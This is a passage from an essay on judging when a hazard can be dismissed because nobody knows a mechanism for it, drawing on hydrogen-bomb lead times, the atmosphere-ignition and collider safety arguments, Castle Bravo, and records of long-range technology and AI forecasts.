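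Then the technical evidence got worse. The physicist Hans Bethe later said in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that there was "no clear technical program that could be followed" when President Truman decided to go ahead in January 1950. According to Bethe's *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, with one assistant, recalculated how much tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, the design needed. The amount was so much higher than Teller's estimate that the economics of the whole programme became doubtful. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), drawing on Bethe's account, concludes that nearly every important assumption behind the design proved wrong within months of Truman's decision. In August 1950, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* stated that it was still impossible to say whether any such weapon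 was feasible.

A sceptic with access to these reports would have had a much stronger case than Rutherford's listeners did in 1933. Specialists had studied the leading design for years and had repeatedly calculated that it would fail.

According to the American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* (2026), in February 1951 Ulam proposed a two-stage bomb that relied on compression. He and Teller described the idea in a report dated 9 March. The bomb's container would direct radiation from a fission bomb so that it compressed a separate supply of fusion fuel. According to *John Ward* (2020), a memoir of a British physicist, Fermi had earlier concluded that compressing the fuel made no difference. The negative result about the old design had depended partly on that assumption, which the new design overturned.

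On 1 November 1952, after a lead time of just under 20 months, the United States tested a device called Mike in the Marshall Islands. It weighed 82 tons, too much to use as a weapon, and exploded with the force of 10.4 million tons of TNT.

| Step | Date | Time until the first test |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard thinks of a neutron chain reaction | Late 1933 | Nearly 12 years |
| Hahn and Strassmann discover fission | December 1938 | 6 years 7 months |
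| Frisch and Peierls find that a few kilograms would do | Spring 1940 | Over 5 years |
| Fermi's reactor runs in Chicago | 2 December 1942 | 2 years 7 months |
| Fermi suggests a fusion bomb to Teller | 1941 | About 11 years |
| Ulam and Teller describe the two-stage design | 9 March 1951 | Just under 20 months |

The first four rows give the time to the fission test of July 1945, and the last two give the time to the Mike hydrogen bomb test. Lead time starts with a *workable* mechanism. For the fission bomb, the best starting point is probably the discovery of fission, since Szilard's idea was no use without an element that could sustain a chain reaction. For the hydrogen bomb, it is the report of March 1951, because the earlier tube design never worked.

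Ord distinguishes between steps that need insight, where a few talented people can make sudden progress, and steps that need grind, where progress is steady and takes a lot of money or labour. The fission bomb needed a huge amount of grind after the insight. The plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, built mainly to separate uranium, took about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget. By 1951 much of the grind needed for a hydrogen bomb was done. The United States had fission bombs to use as triggers, a weapons laboratory and early computers, and mainly lacked the idea. How safe it is to count on a long lead time therefore depends on how much work would be left if somebody had the missing idea tomorrow.

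The lead time can even be zero. The fuel in a later hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo in 1954, contained both lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers knew how lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion but thought that lithium-7 would do nothing. It did react, the yield was about three times what they expected, and they learned of the mechanism only from the explosion itself. For Mike, by contrast, the physicist John Wheeler's group had predicted the yield to within 30 percent, according to *John Archibald Wheeler* (2019).

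### Known to whom

Only people with access to the secret had the 20 months of lead time. Britain's weapons scientists, who wanted a hydrogen bomb of their own, did not know what Ulam and Teller had done, because American law forbade sharing it. The Soviet physicists Andrei Sakharov and Yakov Zel'dovich had to reinvent the two-stage design. The public got no warning from the design. Similarly, physicists who saw no route to a chain reaction in 1937 did not know that the Admiralty had Szilard's patent.

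Secrecy weakens the argument most over short horizons, where it otherwise seems strongest. Suppose an outsider would have an 80 percent chance of knowing of no mechanism even if a hazard were coming, whether within three years or within 20. With the other numbers as before, the chance of the hazard within 20 years is 9.0 percent instead of 4.7, and the chance within three years is 1.8 percent instead of 0.1, so not having heard of a mechanism gives that outsider almost no evidence that the hazard isn't coming.

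Outsiders can sometimes notice the secrecy itself. Soviet physicists realised in 1940 that the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent scientists began to disappear from the journals. But this was a clue for specialists who already knew about fission, and most people learned from the news about Hiroshima that atomic bombs were possible.

### How the argument would have done

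The chemist Frederick Soddy warned in 1903 that the Earth was a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator to go off. A sceptic could have replied on every 1 January from 1904 to 1938 that no atomic bomb would arrive soon, because nobody knew how to make one. If "soon" meant within three years, the sceptic would have been right all 35 times. If it meant within 20 years, the sceptic would have been right the first 22 times and wrong the last 13, from 1926 on.

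The three-year prediction could not have failed where the lead time was more than six years, but it did fail for the hydrogen bomb, which had a shorter lead time. Every January from 1942 to 1951, a sceptic with full access to the secret work could have said that nobody had a workable design and so no bomb would come within three years. That prediction would have been right eight times and wrong in 1950 and 1951. The same prediction over 20 years would have been wrong every time.

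The next table applies the formula for a fixed lead time to the two illustrative cases, with the same starting chances and the same 90 percent. The zeros are artificial because nobody knows a hazard's lead time in advance.

| Lead time | Chance over 3 years, starting from 2% | Chance over 20 years, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 1.0% | 10% |
| 6.5 years | 0% | 7.7% |
| 12 years | 0% | 4.7% |
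| 20 years or more | 0% | 0% |

If the lead time is as short as the hydrogen bomb's, the lack of a known mechanism only halves the risk over the next three years and barely lowers it over the next 20. But a sceptic who has good reason to expect a lead time of decades can use the lack of a mechanism to dismiss a hazard for decades.

Six and a half years and 20 months should not be treated as typical, because the fission bomb was a wartime project and the hydrogen bomb followed the shock of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. With ordinary peacetime funding, both would probably have taken longer. However, the Manhattan Project's engineers gave up on centrifuges for separating uranium, and small teams made them work after the war with fairly minor innovations. Ord estimates that centrifuges are about 50 times as efficient as the other methods, so a better choice early on might have saved much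 of the work.

Physicists also knew from early in the century that some atoms contained a great deal of energy. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings, and by 1904 Rutherford was writing about an enormous store of energy in radioactive atoms. Physicists did not yet have a way to release it quickly. For many proposed hazards, nobody has measured a comparable source of potential harm, so the lack of a mechanism leaves much more to explain.

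People remember the atomic bomb because it worked, and more easily forget the hopes that failed. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether disks of radium would soon light people's bicycles. In the early 1930s, a Berlin physicist and a colleague tried to use lightning on a Swiss mountain to accelerate particles and split atoms, and the physicist was optimistic about the results. Szilard spent years hoping for a chain reaction in beryllium or indium, and a sceptic who dismissed both elements would have been right.

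## Dismissals that rest on physics or on nature's own experiments

The dismissal is strongest when someone argues for the constancy assumption instead of taking it for granted. Physicists have done this in two ways. They have calculated that a feared process would die out under any conditions people could create, and they have pointed out that the process has already happened in nature, often more violently, without harm. Either argument, if it works, gives a reason to think nobody will ever find a mechanism. Harrington attempted the calculation in a 1940 article on uranium, but it failed because it covered only one arrangement of the material.

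### Igniting the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released would fuse still more. Hans Bethe soon estimated that this was very unlikely, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to the physicist Arthur Compton, and the two concluded that further experiments were necessary. The United States tested the bomb in July 1945 without doing those experiments. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin summarised the theoretical case in a classified Los Alamos report a year later.

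Nuclear burning can spread through air only if fusion supplies energy faster than the hot air loses it. The fragments from each fusion heat the surrounding nuclei, which pass some of their energy to electrons. The hot electrons give off X-rays, which carry energy away because air is transparent to them. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated the rates of energy gain and loss over a range of temperatures and found that the loss was always greater.

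They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. Burning dies out wherever it is above 1. The factor falls as the air gets hotter, to only about 1.6 just beyond a temperature of 10 million electron volts, or more than 100 billion degrees. The report called this "disquieting", in a passage that Wiescher quotes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*. A real bomb heats the air to a few million degrees, at which nitrogen nuclei rarely overcome their electrical repulsion and fuse.

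A margin of 1.6 would be thin for a best guess, but it is more reassuring here because the three men chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger where they lacked data. One version of the calculation assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they touched. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reaction. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused even less readily than the 1946 calculation had assumed.

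Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the report left open a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. The report gave no probability of disaster. The figure people usually quote comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Buck, Compton said that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less.

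Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that number. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large. In a letter from the 1970s, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Bethe had written, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

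Bethe was right that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but in July 1945 ignition still counted as a risk in Bostrom's sense because nobody had yet measured the key reaction.

### A forecast that failed

Many of the same institutions and methods produced a bad mistake nine years later. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but it yielded 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, report that about 665 islanders were overexposed to radiation. A member of a Japanese fishing crew died.

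The usual explanation, also given in the account of lead times above, is that the designers overlooked the contribution of lithium-7 in the fuel. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the test as their main example of a model that was too narrow. But Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. Modern computer codes at Los Alamos, where they work, show that lithium-7 reactions added little to the yield. At their request, colleagues at Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, checked this with Livermore's codes and got similar results.

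Correcting the estimate of how readily fast neutrons make tritium from lithium-7 does not account for Castle Bravo's unexpected extra yield. The lithium explanation was plausible because the first published estimate appeared on the day of the test, and by July Los Alamos had a figure more than six times as high. Bates and Chadwick suspect other weaknesses in the calculations, perhaps in how they described materials under extreme conditions, and say that the real reason may never be fully understood. Castle Bravo is therefore no longer a good example of a mechanism that people discovered only when the bomb went off, but it is still an example of experts being wrong by a factor of more than two when they knew the stakes were high and had good theories.

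An error that large in the ignition calculation could have used up a margin of 1.6, but the two calculations had different purposes. The Bravo designers wanted the most likely yield, and a best estimate can miss in either direction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted to know whether burning could spread even on assumptions that favoured it, so most of their errors would have made the air look more dangerous than it was. Anyone who uses a calculation to dismiss a hazard needs one whose assumptions favour the hazard in this way.

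### What nature has already tried

Sometimes people can dismiss a hazard without understanding it. In the 1960s, chemists thought they had found a new form of water, called polywater, in very thin glass or quartz tubes. A 1969 letter to the journal *Nature* warned that if polywater was more stable than ordinary water, a small amount that escaped might convert the oceans. Critics replied that this would already have happened, since water has been in contact with quartz for billions of years. Polywater turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. The critics did not need to know that, but they did have to assume that polywater would form in nature if it could form at all. If only a laboratory could have made it, the survival of the oceans would not have been evidence that it was safe.

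Physicists have relied on the same kind of argument for particle colliders, which smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Ord and colleagues describe three fears about them:

- Empty space might not be in its lowest energy state. A violent collision could then set off vacuum decay, a bubble of lower-energy space that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.
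- A collision might make a strangelet, a clump of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the two ordinary kinds. If it was stable and negatively charged, it could attract nuclei and convert them, and eventually the whole Earth.
- A collision might make a microscopic black hole that swallowed the planet.

Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years, many of them at higher energies than any collider can reach, and the Moon has survived. This record is much stronger evidence than a few decades without a disaster because it consists of trials of the feared process itself.

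The calculation is the one for a quiet record, with collisions in place of years. Suppose the Moon has undergone *N* times as many relevant collisions as a collider will produce, and let *p* be the chance that the collider's whole run ends in catastrophe. If *p* is small, the chance that the Moon would have survived is about

e^(−*Np*).

In 1999, a group of physicists made this comparison for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York State. In the revised version of their report, *N* is about 100,000 on their most cautious assumptions. The Moon would then have had practically no chance of surviving if *p* were 1 in 1,000, but a 37 percent chance if *p* were 1 in 100,000, so its survival is hardly evidence against a risk of the latter size. By the one-in-ten standard, the record rules out only risks above about 1 in 43,000.

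### A bound is not an estimate

Kent stresses that these figures are upper bounds, not estimates, and that they are all consistent with zero risk, which is what current theory implies. Readers may wrongly conclude that physicists found a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the Earth, or that any small bound is low enough to show safety.

The physicists themselves made the second mistake. In the first version of its report, the Brookhaven group described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". A group from the European laboratory CERN derived a bound of 1 in 50 million for RHIC's planned ten years and concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Over that period, the same bound would allow up to about a 63 percent chance that the collider would destroy the Earth. The Brookhaven group withdrew its reassurances after Kent criticised them.

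Kent tests whether a bound is reassuring by itself by asking whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was as high as the bound allows. With 6 billion people alive at the time, a risk of 1 in 50 million corresponds to 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 to 60,000. He doubts that anyone would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. His point applies only to the bounds taken alone, and the Brookhaven group also had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets do not exist, which it considered sufficient.

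The bounds also varied with the assumptions behind them. The Brookhaven group's revised figures ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion, depending on how the group assumed collisions might produce strangelets.

### How colliders differ from cosmic rays

When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus on the Moon, the nucleus is almost at rest, so the products of the collision fly onward at high speed. They may break up as they slow down, or pass through without reacting. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the products can be almost at rest. A slow strangelet might survive and start converting nuclei where a fast one would not. The Moon could therefore have survived any number of cosmic-ray collisions without any of them producing a slow strangelet.

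The CERN group tried to close this gap by looking at cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strangelets these collisions made would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, end up inside newly forming stars, and destroy them. Astronomers can compare that prediction with the number of supernovae they see. These collisions are more like those in a collider, but the argument is longer, with around 30 steps by Ord and colleagues' count. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3 percent.

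In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom point out that arguments from the Earth's survival also have to allow for a selection effect. For black holes and strangelets, they could avoid the problem by using evidence from objects whose destruction would not have killed us, such as other planets and the many stars more than 10 billion years old. This does not work for vacuum decay, because its bubble travels at the speed of light. Nobody can see it coming, and people can observe only regions it has not yet reached.

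Instead, they used the age of the Earth, which formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. From this they inferred that sterilising events happen at most about once per billion years. The Brookhaven report suggested that nature causes such events at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would, so they put the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion a year.

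Kent disputed both steps in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. If catastrophes destroy planets at a constant rate, a planet that forms late has the same chance of lasting another four billion years as one that forms early, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence about the rate. The inference works only for catastrophes that can also ruin a place before its planets form, which black holes, strangelets and asteroids would not generally do.

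This is a sound objection to using the Earth's age for every hazard, but it barely weakens the bound on vacuum decay, which would destroy a region whether or not it had planets yet. Kent's objection to the factor of 1,000 is more serious. Under the Brookhaven group's most conservative assumptions, the factor is only 10, which weakens the bound to one in 10 billion a year. But if Thomas is right about selection effects, the correction was unnecessary and the Earth's own survival counts as evidence too.

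### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues argue that readers should not adopt that number as their own, because it holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

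The report supplies only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Say that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The result is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001,

or just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the physicists refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would barely change.

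One in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure for the rate of serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Physicists may well make fewer errors, but they would have to make vastly fewer to justify a figure of one in a billion.

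An argument can be flawed at three levels. The calculation may contain a slip, such as the mix-up between metric and imperial units that led to the loss of a NASA Mars probe in 1999. The model may leave out something important. The first arguments that colliders were safe ignored selection effects, and RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed that out. Or the background theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake.

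When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument nearly always raises the total estimate, because the true risk can't be much lower but could be much higher. With an estimate of 30 percent, a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower.

The formula's weak point is P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The table shows how much the formula's result depends on this value when the report's own figure is one in a billion.

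| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total if risk given a flaw is 1 in 100 | Total if it is 1 in 1,000 | Total if it is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 910 million |

Ord and colleagues applied this to the Large Hadron Collider shortly before it started up. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The probability of disaster if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be the final safety assessment.

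That seems too demanding. A flaw in a safety argument only returns people to what they would have believed without the argument, which for strangelets was already reassuring. By Kent's list, a disaster at RHIC would require strange matter to be stable, some of it to have a negative charge, the collider to produce it, the product to survive slowing down, and a runaway reaction to follow. If each of these had a one-in-ten chance given the ones before it, the chance of disaster would be 1 in 100,000. The one-in-ten odds are invented, and theorists would put several of them much lower, but they show that putting the risk at 0.15 percent is not especially bold.

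*Probing the Improbable* contains an incorrect account of lithium-7, but the flaw is harmless because Castle Bravo still supports the paper's claim that good scientists can badly misjudge high-stakes experiments. The flaw in Harrington's article mattered, because what Harrington called impossible later happened.

Without some limit on P(*X* | not *A*), the formula would become an argument from mere possibility. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two possibilities cancel out. That answer depends on the lack of a mechanism, so it does not apply to colliders, where physicists had described specific, if speculative, ways a collision might cause harm.

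### More than one argument

A second argument for safety can lower the estimated risk far more than extra precision in the first. For example, each argument might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk might be one in a thousand if every argument is flawed and one in a billion otherwise. The total risk is then about one in a million with one argument. With two arguments whose flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, so the total risk falls to about two in a billion.

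But the flaws are seldom fully independent. Kent notes that the cosmic-ray bounds rely on some of the same physics as the theoretical case, so a surprise in the theory might undermine both. If the failure of one argument gave the other a one-in-ten chance of failing too, the total would be about one in 10 million, a tenfold improvement instead of a 500-fold one.

Giddings and Mangano's 2008 analysis of black holes at the LHC shows how to build arguments that back each other up. As Ord and colleagues summarise it, several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once. If those theories are wrong, a second argument applies. Black holes would have to lose their electric charge quickly for those from a collider to be dangerous when those made by cosmic rays had been harmless. Physicists think that black holes that failed to evaporate would not lose their charge quickly either.

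If that is wrong as well, the third argument rests on how fast a stable, neutral black hole would grow. In some theories, it would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet's natural lifetime. In the theories where it would grow quickly, cosmic rays should also have produced black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to capture them. Those black holes would have destroyed the stars long ago, but astronomers still observe old white dwarfs and neutron stars.

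The useful evidence comes from the old stars, and the LHC's own record adds almost nothing to it. The LHC has been colliding particles since 2009 without a catastrophe, but by the one-in-ten standard, 17 such years rule out only catastrophe rates above about 14 percent a year.

### When such a dismissal holds

A calculation can justify dismissing a hazard if it covers every way people might start the process, assumes the more dangerous value wherever data are missing, and leaves a margin larger than the errors experts make in similar work. For atomic bombs and the atmosphere, the 1946 report came close to meeting these conditions, and the Oak Ridge measurements supplied what it lacked. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as the first atomic test, and the air did not ignite. The calculation and the measurements had to come first because igniting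 the air would have been catastrophic.

Natural events are evidence that artificial ones are safe only if they share whatever might make the artificial ones dangerous, including how fast the products move afterwards. The natural events must also have been far more numerous than the artificial ones will be, and any damage must be visible to someone who survived it. Cosmic-ray collisions on the Moon meet the last two conditions but not clearly the first. Dense stars are better evidence about black holes because they can stop even fast-moving ones.

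The case for dismissing a risk must be stronger when the stakes are higher. Kent points out that British rules on radioactive waste would not allow a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. Scaled up to the world's population, the limit is roughly one in a million billion a year, even without counting future generations. None of the cosmic-ray bounds is close to being that low. Someone who accepts this limit can still dismiss the risk from colliders, but only by relying on theory as well as the cosmic-ray evidence.

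Most proposed existential risks fail the condition that similar events occur in nature. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound does not generally cover disasters that become possible only through new technology, such as nuclear war and engineered microorganisms. Cosmic rays have caused collisions like those in a collider for billions of years, but nuclear war has no natural equivalent.

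## How predictions that something was far off have fared

When neither a calculation nor a natural experiment can rule out a hazard, people usually fall back on the judgement that the technology behind it is far off. Experts have made some famous mistakes of this kind, which the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted into two groups in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has the relevant facts but won't follow them to their conclusion. In a failure of imagination, the decisive fact is still undiscovered, and the forecaster doesn't allow that it might exist. Sandberg, in *Don't Worry*, thinks the 1940 reassurance about uranium was related to both.

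By June 1943, British intelligence had agents' reports of a German long-range rocket and aerial photographs that seemed to show it, but Frederick Lindemann, the physicist who advised Winston Churchill during the Second World War, suspected a hoax. He assumed the rocket would burn solid fuel, as British rockets did, which would have made it absurdly heavy for the range in question. The German rocket, the V-2, burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, and the first one hit London on 8 September 1944. Liquid-fuel rockets had flown since 1926, so Lindemann could have worked this out. He was right that a pilotless aircraft was a more likely weapon, and the V-1 flying bomb arrived nearly three months before the V-2.

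Wilbur Wright was wrong about his own invention. In a speech to a French flying club in 1908, he confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers had just tested a glider that produced far less lift than they had calculated. Part of the trouble lay in the published figures they had relied on, which Wright did not yet know, so his mistake was closer to a failure of imagination. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements, and in December 1903 they flew. (A later biography turned the fifty years into a thousand, which makes a better story.)

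Anecdotes like these show that well-placed experts can be badly wrong, but not how often. If people confidently denied that a thousand inventions were near and were right 97 percent of the time, the 30 mistakes would still be enough to fill a book. People rarely collect the correct denials, because no invention soon followed to draw attention to them.

A forecast can also be reasonable and still look foolish. Suppose Wright had meant that flight had a 2 percent chance of arriving each year, which makes the average wait fifty years. Flight would then have had a 4 percent chance of arriving within two years. Someone who made the same forecast about 25 inventions should expect about one of them to arrive within two years.

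There are also anecdotes of people predicting that something was near when it wasn't. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece against heavy regulation of AI, quotes him admitting that this was "way early". Cheaper readings had led hospitals to do more scans, and he had based his idea of the job on one former student who only interpreted scans. But he was much closer about the technology than about the profession, since he also said that about a hundred AI systems for reading scans now have federal approval.

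### Checking old forecasts in bulk

Researchers can avoid this selection by taking a whole batch of old forecasts and checking every one they can. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) extracted 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. She could determine the outcomes of 435. A forecast counted as successful if its error was no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a 1970 forecast for 1990 succeeded if the event happened between 1984 and 1996.

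By that standard, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35 percent. Among technology forecasts, 37 percent did. The success rate was nearly the same for forecasts of ten years, of 11 to 20 years and of more than 20, but the window widens with the horizon, so longer forecasts could miss by more years and still count as successes. Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for expert opinion. But nearly all the expert opinions came from a single 1964 report, so the low rate may reflect that report more than experts in general.

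Mullins found that the forecast dates were as likely to be too late as too early. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study that Mullins co-wrote, found the same. Mullins could measure the error in a date only when the event had eventually happened, so the comparison leaves out forecasts of things that still haven't arrived. Including them would shift the balance towards dates that were too early.

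In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought likely by the end of the century. According to *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), about 80 percent of their forecasts about computers and communication were correct, but fewer than half were correct in all other fields. Albright attributes the difference to computing's steadily rising capability and falling costs, which were already visible in 1967.

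Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, checked forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and found an average accuracy of 0.76, much higher than Mullins's 35 percent. They also found that 89 percent of the forecasts named directions of research that had produced results or still looked promising. That is an easier test than getting the date right, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

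| Study | Forecasts checked | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 | Up to 33 years | About 80% correct for computers and communication, under 50% elsewhere |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts from 16 documents | 10 years or more | 35% came true close to the predicted date |
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology, forecast in the 1990s | 20 to 30 years | Average accuracy of 0.76 |

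These studies mostly test claims that something *will* happen, so they bear on denials only indirectly. They give sceptics some support, since someone who had bet in 1967 against every item on Kahn and Wiener's list would have won more than half the bets. But that person would have done worst on computing. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technology were more accurate than others, and Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about information technologies were more accurate than those about physical ones. A general rule that technology arrives late is therefore a poor guide to AI.

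This record is weak evidence about *confident* denials, because the old forecasters seldom gave probabilities. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, many of their forecasts were also too vague to check, and the systematic studies share many of these limitations. We can only test whether people were too sure that something was distant if their probabilities were recorded beforehand.

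### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Roughly half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes how the forecasting exercise worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. Finally, the merged groups saw one another's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and most spent dozens of hours taking part. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Nobody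 could check forecasts for 2100 in time to award prizes, so on those questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

In the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left, and a catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and, for AI, from a post the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar.

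| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |

Four months of argument hardly changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they could not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future.

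The experts were also an unusual sample. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement quotes its report as saying that about 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on existential risk, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. Another reader noted that in a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, which is plausible, but nobody had measured it.

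By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the forecasts against those answers and lists four surprises about AI. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). The fourth came in July 2025, when AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians.

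| What happened | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than there was, but someone who had trusted them equally on the subject should now favour the experts. The Olympiad result alone was 3.7 times as likely on the experts' forecast as on the other group's. The four results together would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but rapid progress in language models contributed to all of them, so the real shift is much smaller.

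Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, though they had underestimated it in AI. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

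The same check contains some good evidence for the dismissal. Individual participants did no better than a rule that predicted no change. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and that rule is hard to beat on those. But a rule that extended the current trend also did as well as individual participants. The two rules give nearly the same answer for slow-moving quantities but diverge quickly for AI, where anybody who predicted no change in 2022 would have been badly wrong.

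### Faster than most people expected

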